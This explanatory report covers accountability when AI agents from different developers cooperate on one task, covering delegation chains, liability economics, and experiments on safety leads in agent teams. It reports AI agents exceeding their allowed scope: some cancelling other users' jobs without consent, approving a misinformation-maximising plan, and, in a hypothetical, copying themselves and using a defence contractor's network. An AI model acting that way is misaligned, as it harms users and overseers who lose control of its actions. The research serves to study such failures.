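# Assigning one accountable controller over cooperating AI agents from different developers

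## Agents from several developers working on one task

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan and carry out actions towards a goal that a person has set. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code, process documents and place orders. Some tasks pass through several agents, which may come from different companies. If the joint result does harm, it can be unclear who was in charge of the whole task and who is accountable for the harm. One proposed remedy is to name a single controller, a person or organisation that directs the agents and is accountable for what they do.

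### What an agent is, and who stands behind it

An agent, unlike a chatbot, works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a model that plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used more concrete criteria to catalogue 30 widely used agents. A product had to do most of a task independently, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer, and cope with vague requests. Nearly all 30 ran on one of three model families (GPT, Claude or Gemini), so the company selling an agent often did not build the model inside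 it. The word "developer" here covers both companies.

Suppose a clinic uses a purchasing agent from developer A to restock its vaccines. That agent deals with a wholesaler's agent from developer B, a freight company's agent from developer C and a payment company's agent from developer D. The clinic and the three companies are the deployers, since each puts an agent to work for its own purposes. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The deployer is usually also the principal, but not always. The payment company runs the payment agent, but the agent moves the clinic's money, so the clinic is the principal for that payment.

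The purchasing agent in this case is also the orchestrator, the agent or software that splits a task, hands out the parts and assembles the results. Logistics Viewpoints' *Architecting Agentic Operations for Supply Chain* (2026) gives a fuller example, in which a company is about to fail an important customer and wants to save the order without losing its margin. The orchestrator breaks that goal into assessing the constraints, generating options, checking that they are feasible and carrying out the fix. It then calls on separate agents for order promising, transport, compliance, warehousing and customer messages. Each of these agents handles its own part, and only the orchestrator tracks the overall objective.

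Agents from different companies need a common way to communicate. The best known is the Agent2Agent Protocol, or A2A, an open standard that Google announced in April 2025 and passed to the Linux Foundation two months later. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) explains that an agent publishes a machine-readable card listing what it can do and how others must identify themselves. Another agent reads the card and sends a request, and the receiving agent can open a task with a status such as working, input required, completed or failed. The requesting agent can track the task, supply missing information or cancel it, but it cannot see the other agent's reasoning, memory or tools.

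The receiving agent may pass part of the work and some of its authority to another agent, creating a delegation chain. Srinivasan points out on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that such a chain can form without any person choosing the particular combination of agents. The orchestrator can select them while the task is running, and a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

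### The power to direct and the duty to answer

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task involves transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing the work. These are not always transferred together. Julie Linn Teigland, an executive at the professional services firm EY, raised this difficulty in TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, asking "is orchestration control?" and, separately, "Is it accountability?"

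The controller has the power to set the agents' instructions, grant or withdraw permissions, and stop the work. The controller also has a duty to answer for the result, which means explaining what happened, putting it right and paying where payment is due. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a technical proposal for agent identity, makes a similar distinction between delegation, which gives an agent a temporary right to act, and ownership, which ties the agent to the human responsible for it. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission lapses when that period ends, but Alice is still the agent's owner. Pairing each agent with an owner works well enough for Alice, but it leaves open who answers for a result that four agents with four owners produced together.

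A party can be held responsible for failures it has no power to prevent. Suppose the clinic requires a pharmacist to approve every order, but the approval screen shows only a product name and a price. If the shipment goes wrong in transit, the pharmacist will have signed off on it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to this position, in which a human operator absorbs liability for a failure that the operator could not have prevented. The arrangement is unfair, and it does little for safety because the person threatened with blame cannot act on the threat. Owners of agents can end up in a similar position. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people and agents often treated an agent's owner as the responsible party, yet the agents did not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner.

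In the reverse case, a company has the power without the duty. If it picks the specialists and writes the default settings but bears none of the loss, it has little reason to pay for checks. The law may not give it a stronger one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that liability often depends on somebody having failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, possibly neither is liable. This problem arises even with a single agent. With several, a court must also divide responsibility among the companies, even if it knows which company is behind each agent.

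Directing other agents also takes knowledge. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), every accountability system from Roman tort law to the EU's AI Act has presumed that at least one party was both sufficiently involved in causing an outcome and sufficiently informed about it. That is a sweeping claim, but the two conditions are a useful test, and groups of agents can fail it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes such a failure, in which an orchestrator has authority in name but little view of how the agents below it reason, while those agents control the actual operation without knowing the wider context. Naming a company as controller would not change this unless it could also see some of the other agents' work.

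The controller also cannot be an AI agent because, as Reid and colleagues observe, an AI system cannot be sanctioned or held answerable. One agent can have authority over the work of others and direct some of it, but a person or an organisation has to be answerable for that work.

### Three tiers of common governance

How hard it is to find one party that both controls the agents and is accountable for them depends on what the companies already share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

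Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It sets their objectives and permissions, controls the network or file system through which they interact, and can change or stop any of them. An insurer running its own claims-processing agents is an example. A company that buys agents from five developers and runs them all itself also qualifies, because this tier is defined by who governs the agents, not who built them. Singular governance is the only tier where a controller in the full sense plausibly exists already.

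Federated governance begins when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. An agreement layer sets out what the participants owe one another, including how they settle disputes and allocate liability. A technical layer below it consists of message formats, protocols and shared identity systems. The participants may write the rules jointly, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because the countries share a framework. No participant can directly control another's agents, but the parties could at least name a controller in the agreement.

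Open environments have no common authority, so it is hard to see who would have the standing to appoint a controller. An agent may meet others whose owners nobody can identify, and it is safest to assume at first that any of them could be hostile. A deployer can restrict its agent to a narrow job or join other deployers in adopting voluntary standards for identity and trust.

A company can also leave the first tier without noticing. If it built a system to deal with human customers or suppliers and one of them starts using an agent, the system now contains an agent the company does not govern. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent, whatever its kind, which is a weaker requirement than having one party answer for the whole group.

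### How often companies connect their agents

Most companies seemed to keep their agents apart in mid-2026, which makes all this matter less. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that organisations had several agents but rarely coordinated them deliberately. The team had yet to see an organisation intentionally connect agents across multiple business functions through explicit protocols. There were exceptions in coding tools, which launch worker agents to handle parts of a job, and in offices, where different employees' assistants can encounter each other in shared documents and calendars. The report thanks ten people for the industry consultations, so its findings are an informed impression of the market, not a survey.

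The Australian team's finding may already be dated for work inside a single company. Two recent examples are both cases of singular governance. PYMNTS's *Super Agents Are Connecting What Enterprise Software Kept Separate* (2026) reported in July that Levi Strauss had built agents for human resources, finance, IT and retail operations and was connecting them through one interface, which comes close to the kind of case the team had not found. In late August, an engineer at the cloud data company Eon described in Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* how the firm had put three specialist agents of its own assistant behind the A2A protocol. Eon's team would choose A2A again, though the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking.

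There is less evidence of agents cooperating across company lines. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), from 27 August, claims over 150 supporting organisations and production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) gave the same number of supporters in April, and supporting a standard requires less than running agents on it with another company. According to a caption in Rijo's November explainer, 5 of 22 AI firms actually use it.

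In deployments that are described in detail, the other company often has no agent. The Danish wholesaler Lemvigh-Müller sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers, and a group of coordinated agents now checks the confirmations that come back. But SAP's *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller* (2026) reports that around 60% of these confirmations still arrive as unstructured documents, such as PDFs. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers, but according to Reid and colleagues, people still negotiate for the suppliers. An order that runs through four companies' agents from start to finish is therefore best treated as a near prospect. The components exist, and the remaining step is for the supplier to start using an agent too.

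### The spoiled vaccines

In the clinic example, suppose that every company in the chain has taken that step, but no agreement binds all four. The clinic's manager tells the purchasing agent to order $200,000 of refrigerated vaccines. The wholesaler's agent confirms the stock and fills in a shipment record, where a field called max_temp is set to 46. The wholesaler works in Fahrenheit, and 46°F is about 8°C, the usual upper limit for refrigerated vaccines. The purchasing agent copies the record into its transport request. The freight company works in Celsius, and its agent has instructions to book the cheapest vehicle that meets the stated limit. It books an ordinary truck with no cooling, which stays well below 46°C. The truck arrives on time with all of the vaccines spoiled, but the freight agent reports a delivery within limits, and the payment agent releases the clinic's money based on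 that report.

Every agent followed its own instructions, and testing each one alone would probably not have caught the clinic's problem. In a notice from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Tiberio Caetano of the Gradient Institute said: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but still fail to cooperate. Reid and colleagues give a milder example, in which a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange a record for coffee, quantity 18, delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's side reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's side reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Fixed fields normally reduce misunderstanding between agents, but only if both companies attach the same meaning to them.

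Tomašev and colleagues offer a reason why nothing stopped the order. Current agents tend to comply with any request that does not trigger a hard prohibition, so a small mismatch can pass from agent to agent down a chain. They would have agents challenge a request that is permitted but ambiguous, and a temperature with no unit is a clear example.

Like their agents, the companies were poorly placed to catch the mistake. The clinic could have cancelled the order, but it couldn't see how the freight agent interpreted the number. The wholesaler knew what the cargo needed but had no say over the truck, which the freight company chose without that knowledge. The payment company checked only that a delivery report had arrived. Each could assume that checking the units was another company's job, a tendency known as diffusion of responsibility, and the records that would show where the number's meaning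 changed are scattered across all four companies. The clinic has paid for $200,000 of vaccines it cannot use. Who should have been in charge of the whole order, and who should pay for the loss?

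## What naming a responsible lead did in tests of agent teams

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which one company takes charge of agents built by several others. Researchers have tested a smaller version, in which one AI agent becomes its team's lead agent, with responsibility for the joint result and authority over the other agents' work. A lead agent cannot be a controller, but these tests can show whether a team behaves differently when one member is responsible for the whole, and whether an orchestrator is enough by itself.

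### Teams that failed with a manager in place

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with safety or ethics. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal, such as a plan to make a bank's lending more profitable, and two asked for software. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than a single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused some of the consulting jobs, which raised their ethics scores, but about 78% of the gap remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters also rated the teams' proposals lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

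The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager agent split a task into parts, any constraint it left out of a part tended to disappear. Agents working on financial projections never considered ethics, while a single agent saw the whole problem. Agents also failed to correct one another. Some raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

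Rearranging the teams did little to help. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams with different sizes, roles and chains of command, and the hierarchical teams scored slightly worse on both business and ethics. The choice of model mattered more. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in consulting and in one of the software tasks but persisted in the other. The gap was largely absent with OpenAI's GPT models, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone.

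Four members of that group then looked for a remedy. Their paper, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), reused the earlier tasks with five Anthropic models, so it extends the first study but does not independently confirm it. For the software tasks, the standard team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders worked in a shared folder but could not message each other. The manager could read the files but had no tools to edit them.

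In the first task, the team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. A program that treats everybody gets a perfect score, so the score reflects how a team balanced safety against cost more than how skilled it was.

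The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times per model. The team caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent did, by about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five, so stronger models had not removed the problem. Each team already had an orchestrator, a manager that planned and divided the work, but no agent had the job of making sure that the finished program was safe.

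### One agent responsible for the whole

The researchers then tried several changes to the standard team. In one, the manager had to make one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for the whole system before dividing up the work, and gave every coder a copy. A third combined these two changes, and a fourth gave all nine agents a group chat. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the safety score, pooled over the five models. The second column is for the other software task, a news recommender.

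| Set-up compared with the standard team | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Single agent in place of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

On the sepsis task, just naming a lead raised the score by 0.264 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than replacing the team with a single agent did. Adding the document brought the gain to 0.318. With Mythos Preview, the combination raised the score by 84 points out of a possible 100, so the standard team had caught fewer than one case in six. Srinivasan and colleagues also compared how the set-ups did in bad runs, using the 10th percentile instead of the average. The combination was again the most reliable, and the lead without the document came next.

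The lead worked better with some models than with others. It recovered 23 of the 36 missing points with Opus 4.7 and none with Opus 4.1, although only 5 were missing there. Only the combination reliably brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent.

Two of the failed alternatives resemble what companies might agree to do without appointing anyone. In one, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw in any module. In the other, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who was responsible for deciding what to do. Neither closed the gap on the sepsis task, nor did having agents review each other's work, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

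These failures help narrow down why the lead succeeded. When every coder was responsible, each could act but could also expect the seven others to do so. The manager had sole responsibility for the concerns that reached it, but it couldn't edit the program and depended on coders to notice problems. The lead had sole responsibility for the whole program and could repair what it found. The researchers did not vary these factors separately, so one of them may explain most of the lead's success.

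The news recommender test gave weaker support for naming a lead. The team had to pick 50 articles that would attract many views but contain almost no misinformation. These goals also conflicted, because the most viewed articles were mostly false. Teams scored 3 points below a single agent with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points below with the other models. Naming a lead alone added 1.5 points on average, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and with Opus 4.1 the score fell by almost 6 points. Combining the lead with the document worked better, bringing the team within a few points of a single agent on every model except Opus 4.6, where the team stayed 8 points behind.

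For the consulting proposals, the researchers added an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command and gave it explicit authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, adding the lead was enough to raise the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Teams using most of the other models had smaller ethical shortfalls to correct. Another Claude model assigned the scores, though a second, smaller Claude judge ranked the proposals in much the same way.

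### Testing, noticing and fixing

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which social psychologists have studied in bystanders to emergencies. A coding agent assigned one module may never run the complete program and so never see that it misses most sepsis cases. If it does see this, it may treat the problem as another agent's job. Users often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, since one that rewrites other people's files can do damage. But if every agent on a team does this, none takes responsibility for the whole program.

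To test the explanation, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had seen it harm patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation. If teams did worse because they skipped these steps, teams and single agents that took the same steps should have similar scores.

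The researchers checked this with a mediation analysis, a regression that adds the suspected causes one at a time and tracks how much of the original difference remains. Single agents started 0.241 ahead of the standard team. Accounting for testing cut the gap to 0.184, and also accounting for whether an agent had noticed harm cut it to 0.168. Adding attempts to fix the problem reduced it to 0.039, so the three behaviours together accounted for 84% of the gap. The same steps reduced the safety lead's advantage from 0.264 to 0.064, so 76% of its benefit was associated with more testing, noticing and fixing.

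The safety document seems to have worked differently. The three behaviours accounted for only 6% of its benefit, and agents that had the document did not test more often. The researchers infer that the document made coders more cautious within their own modules. That would explain why the document and the lead worked better together than either did alone.

The mediation result is less well supported than the gains themselves. The researchers assigned the set-ups at random, so the lead caused the higher scores on the sepsis task. But they only observed the testing and fixing, so some other feature of the better runs could have produced both the fixes and the high scores. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its labels despite instructions not to reason backwards from the outcome. On the news recommender, the three behaviours explained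 only 16% of the gap between teams and single agents, and that share was not statistically significant.

These teams differed greatly from the agents in the clinic's vaccine order. All nine agents ran on one model from one developer and shared a goal, and the lead could open any file in a common folder. The clinic has no such access to the freight company's software, and another developer's agent might not obey the clinic. The lead's responsibility also existed only in its instructions. The lead had no legal duty to answer for the result and no money to lose, so the experiment cannot show whether liability would make a company equally careful.

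### Who could have prevented the outcome

A mathematical argument also supports giving one party the final say. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) represent a decision as a tree in which the parties take turns, each party sees every earlier move, and each path ends in an outcome. A party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point along the path, it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more parties are responsible for the same outcome.

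In the main example, the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have saved the bill, the President by signing it and Congress by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can rule out such cases only if it is what they call an elected dictatorship, in which every path reaches a point where one party can choose any of the possible outcomes. With only two parties, one must have that power from the start.

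If the last party to move had a real choice and chose the bad outcome, it is responsible. An earlier party is also responsible if it could have made a move that ruled out that outcome. Preventing this overlap means letting no earlier move rule out any outcome, which leaves the entire choice to whoever moves last.

By this definition, at least three of the four companies share responsibility for the spoiled vaccines. The clinic could have cancelled the order, the wholesaler could have kept the stock, and the freight company could have declined the job. The theorem does not strictly apply to them, because it assumes that everyone sees all earlier moves, and the clinic could not see them. It also excludes simultaneous decisions such as a majority vote by paper ballot, which can avoid diffusion without a dictator.

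The theorem also doesn't imply that having a final decision-maker is enough to prevent diffusion of responsibility. In the American example, Congress can force either result, by rejecting a bill or overriding a veto, yet it still shares responsibility with the President. To eliminate diffusion, the other parties would also have to lose their power to block the outcome. In the vaccine order, the freight company would then be unable to refuse a shipment it believed to be unsafe. Keeping that safeguard seems worth some overlap in responsibility.

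Srinivasan and colleagues note that Naumov and Tao's theorem does not predict the experimental results, because the two studies define diffusion of responsibility differently. Naumov and Tao study who could have prevented an outcome, while the experiments measured whether agents that would fix a problem when alone fail to fix it in a team. A controller could help reduce those failures even if several companies remain to blame in Naumov and Tao's sense.

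### Central coordination by itself

Unlike a lead with a duty to protect the whole, an orchestrator only runs the work, and the evidence for orchestrators is mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with equal computing budgets. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results before combining them. In the decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals until they reached a consensus.

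Centralised and decentralised teams succeeded about equally often, at 46.3% and 47.7%, while a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time. Results differed greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent and decentralised teams 75% better. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, centralised teams did 50% worse than a single agent and decentralised teams 42% worse.

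Centralised teams looked better than other teams on a measure of how far errors multiply as work passes between agents. Kim and colleagues set a single agent at 1 and estimated 4.4 for centralised teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for agents that worked separately and had their answers combined without any checking. But this measure did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. Centralised teams lost track of facts established earlier in 8.3% of cases, against 11.2% for decentralised teams. They had no advantage over decentralised teams on numerical errors, which include unit-conversion mistakes like the one that ruined the vaccines. The rate was 18.3% for both, against at least 20.9% for single agents.

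The same study includes a small test that is closer to the situation of several developers. On one web-research benchmark, the researchers tried 13 mixed teams, which combined different models, some from different developers. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than centralised teams made up only of a strong model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher than their counterparts. The researchers call the test preliminary, and adding a weaker model to a team can be expected to lower its score, but the results give no sign that an orchestrator makes it easier to combine different models.

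No one appears to have repeated the main comparison directly, and related work has mixed results. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors spread rapidly through teams connected by a central hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones, which seems to contradict the error figures from Kim and colleagues. The results may differ because a hub stops errors when it checks the work but spreads them when it only passes messages on. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes 32.4% of the failures in four kinds of agent system to the agents that carried out the steps, and most of the rest to the orchestrator, which can mislead the whole team with a bad plan.

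Some designs drop assigned roles. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents post their findings to a shared store, and no agent has to finish any particular job. Performance kept improving as the group grew to 128 agents, and when an agent failed at every step, the group lost only that agent's contribution. This design suits a search for information, where a missing contribution does little harm. But somebody has to arrange the cooling for a vaccine shipment, and a team like this could easily leave that undone.

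### Agents that serve different people

Agents from different companies will often have different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents had to share something scarce. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users, in four simulated settings and with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen family. The coordinator did better overall in every setting, although the size of the gap varied with the model.

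In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent.

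Paliskara and colleagues gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Teams of every size did better with either kind of lead than with none. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator. A lead that could only advise could therefore be useful, at least when the main difficulty was that nobody had set priorities.

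Other settings did not need a lead. In one, four agents competed to get software fixes into a release before a deadline. A lead that knew the release manager's priorities and dropped the least important fix brought the team to 97% of the best result, but Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the priorities. In a simulated clinic, each urgent patient had an agent trying to get an appointment in a full calendar. Clearer instructions told every agent to book a same-day visit, not to send the patient elsewhere, and to act on information from another caller. With Opus 5, these instructions raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% reached with a coordinator.

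Naming a lead made little difference when a message arrived too late. In the fourth setting, personal assistants shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often checked out before reading it. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that only a lead could check out. With Opus 5, 47.4% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns with no changes. A simple software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%.

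A check of this kind might have helped the vaccine order more than a lead. A booking system that rejected any temperature without a unit would probably have caught the error before the truck left. The four companies would still need someone with the authority to require that check in all their systems.

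## Which party could be the controller, and why one rather than several

Suppose someone could have compared the freight booking with the wholesaler's storage requirements before the truck left. This check would have cost $3,000 and cut the chance of losing a $200,000 shipment from 6% to 1%, reducing the average loss per order from $12,000 to $2,000. The check saves more than it costs, so somebody ought to pay for it.

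If the clinic and the three companies have agreed to share losses equally, none of them will pay for the check, because it costs $3,000 and would save each of them only $2,500. A party that bore the whole loss would save $10,000 and would buy the check. Any party bearing more than 30% of the loss would come out ahead by buying it.

The four could also split the cost of the check, paying $750 each to save $2,500 each. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, draw on the economist Ronald Coase to argue that contracts are the best way to divide such risks, once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable when there is no contract. But the parties have to know in advance that they will be working together, and an orchestrator may pick the freight agent halfway through the task. They also have to be able to confirm that the check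 took place, which is easy when an inspector sends an invoice but hard when the check is something like reading a record attentively.

### How much of the loss a party must face

Bengt Holmström's economics paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) gives the general version of this problem, for teams in which pay can depend only on the joint result because nobody can observe each member's effort. Let x be the team's output and sᵢ(x) the amount member i receives, with the shares always adding up to x. Effort is efficient when each member works until a little more effort would cost that member as much as it adds to x. But members who care about their own income count only the fraction sᵢ′(x) of that addition, which is the slope of their share. They choose the efficient effort only if every slope equals 1, so that each member gains a full dollar whenever the team does. The slopes of n members would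 then add up to n, but they must add up to 1 because the shares add up to x, so no such rule can work for a team of two or more.

That argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on the paper, proves the result for all other rules. Suppose one member slacks off and output falls by a dollar. Nobody can tell who did it, so the cut in pay has to deter everyone. Each member must lose at least what slacking off would have saved them, about a dollar near the efficient point. Total pay for the n members must therefore fall by about n dollars, although output fell by only one.

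The vaccine order has the same structure, except that the parties divide a loss instead of an output. For all four to have the right incentive, each would have to lose $200,000 whenever the vaccines spoil, or $800,000 in total for a $200,000 loss. The extra $600,000 has to go to somebody outside the team. Holmström proposes that a principal run a scheme that does not balance the budget. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed payment if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Social Science Space calls the outsider a "budget-breaker", such as a venture capitalist who sets the rewards and penalties and keeps what is left.

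The controller must therefore do more than absorb losses. If the care of all four parties matters, putting the whole loss on one of them corrects that party's incentive but leaves the others with none, unless it can reward and penalise them. But the controller should not simply keep the penalties, since it would then make $600,000 from every spoiled shipment.

*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that this remedy does not generally work when team members are risk averse, as a small freight company facing a $200,000 penalty might well be. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, harsh group penalties also fail when the link between effort and outcome is uncertain, and teams may then have to be smaller than is otherwise efficient. The link is uncertain here because vaccines sometimes spoil even after a careful check.

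### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Holmström's theorem concerns how much of a loss a party must face, not which party should face it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party will compare the cost of prevention with the expected cost of the accident and choose the smaller. If the law puts the loss on somebody else, prevention costs more than it needs to, or nobody attempts it.

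Gabison and Xian apply this idea to AI agents and find that it favours making providers liable. Users are badly placed to spot defects in an agent, and often cannot modify it even if they find one. But providers cannot anticipate every use of their agents, so they may face risks they cannot estimate.

In the vaccine order, the cheapest remedy was probably to put a unit next to the number 46. If that would have cost the wholesaler $200, the wholesaler was the cheapest cost avoider and the $3,000 check was unnecessary. But the next failure might begin with a wrong address from the freight agent or a wrong product code from the purchasing agent, and then another party would be the cheapest cost avoider. Calabresi's test picks a party for each kind of accident. A single controller for the whole task is justified only if one party can find the weak points and get the others to fix them for less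 than it would cost the parties to look for them separately. That is plausible for errors that arise as work passes between companies, because a party that sees both sides can spot the mismatch.

### When several parties should answer

Liability can be shared unequally. Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the law expects the freight company to spend $3,000 on the check. If the company skips the check, it is liable for an average loss of $12,000. If it makes the check, it owes nothing for the remaining 1% risk. The clinic bears that risk, so it still has a reason to be careful.

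Holmström's theorem doesn't apply to the negligence rule because payment depends on what each party did as well as on the result. The rule therefore needs good records and a clear standard. Gabison and Xian note that if a system is too opaque for a court to establish who was careless, the court may infer carelessness from the harm itself. The standard also has to specify whose job the check was. If a court finds all four parties negligent for skipping the same check and divides the loss equally, each pays $3,000 on average, no more than the check would have cost.

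When courts cannot separate the causes of a loss, they may use joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. Gabison and Xian expect courts to find this tempting in cases about agents from several providers, because it avoids expert disputes over each one's contribution. It protects the victim well, but its effect on care depends on how the parties divide the loss afterwards. The victim can collect the $200,000 only once. If the party that pays can recover equal shares from the other three, everyone again expects to bear a quarter of the loss. If only one party was careless, it faces the whole amount because it has nobody to share it with.

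Having a sole controller can also make the other parties less careful. Gabison and Xian point out that imposing liability only on the orchestrator gives nobody a reason to improve the agents below it. In the vaccine order, the wholesaler would have no financial reason to spend $200 on a clearer record unless the controller demanded it or paid for it.

Shared liability therefore works best when each party has a distinct job with a known standard, and records show who met that standard. For example, it is easy to hold a carrier liable for ignoring a clearly labelled temperature limit. A single controller is more useful when no party's job clearly covers the failure, as in the vaccine order. The sepsis experiment gives some support for this, since making every coder responsible did not work as well as naming a lead.

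The law could also use both, making the controller liable to the victim for the whole loss and letting it recover money from any company that had fallen below its own standard. The victim would have one party to pursue, and the wholesaler would still have a reason to label its temperatures.

### Testing the candidates

A good controller needs both a reason to prevent the harm and the means to do so. The clinic lost $200,000, so it already had a strong reason to buy the check, but it could not do so effectively because it could not see the freight company's booking.

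*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) proposes choosing the liable party by its ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Relevant factors include what the party knows about the agent, whether it can change the agent's design or operation, and how much money and technical skill it has. A controller must also be easy for a victim to find. The table gives a rough assessment of six candidates for controller in a task like the vaccine order, including a proposed kind of company that AI agents would run.

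| Candidate | Power to direct | Access to information | Ability to pay | Ease of being found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Starts and stops the task | Sees the request and the result | Often low | Usually easy |
| Deployer that starts the task | Sets the first agent's budget and permissions, and can cancel | Knows the purpose but sees little beyond its own agent | Varies | Easy |
| Orchestrator's developer | Designs how the agent chooses and instructs others | May see failures across many customers | Varies, often high | Easy |
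| Model developer | Can change the model but not the task | Knows the model but rarely the task | Usually high | Usually easy |
| Platform where agents meet | Sets rules for members and can exclude them | Can see the messages it carries | Often high | Easy |
| Company run by AI agents | Directs agents that use its credentials | Has a record of each authorised action | Limited to its assets | Easy if registered |

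A user who is a consumer is the weakest candidate for controller. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person in 2030 who taps "Yes" to an offer to speed up their home internet and declines to read the technical details. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Making this person the controller would do little to prevent a repeat.

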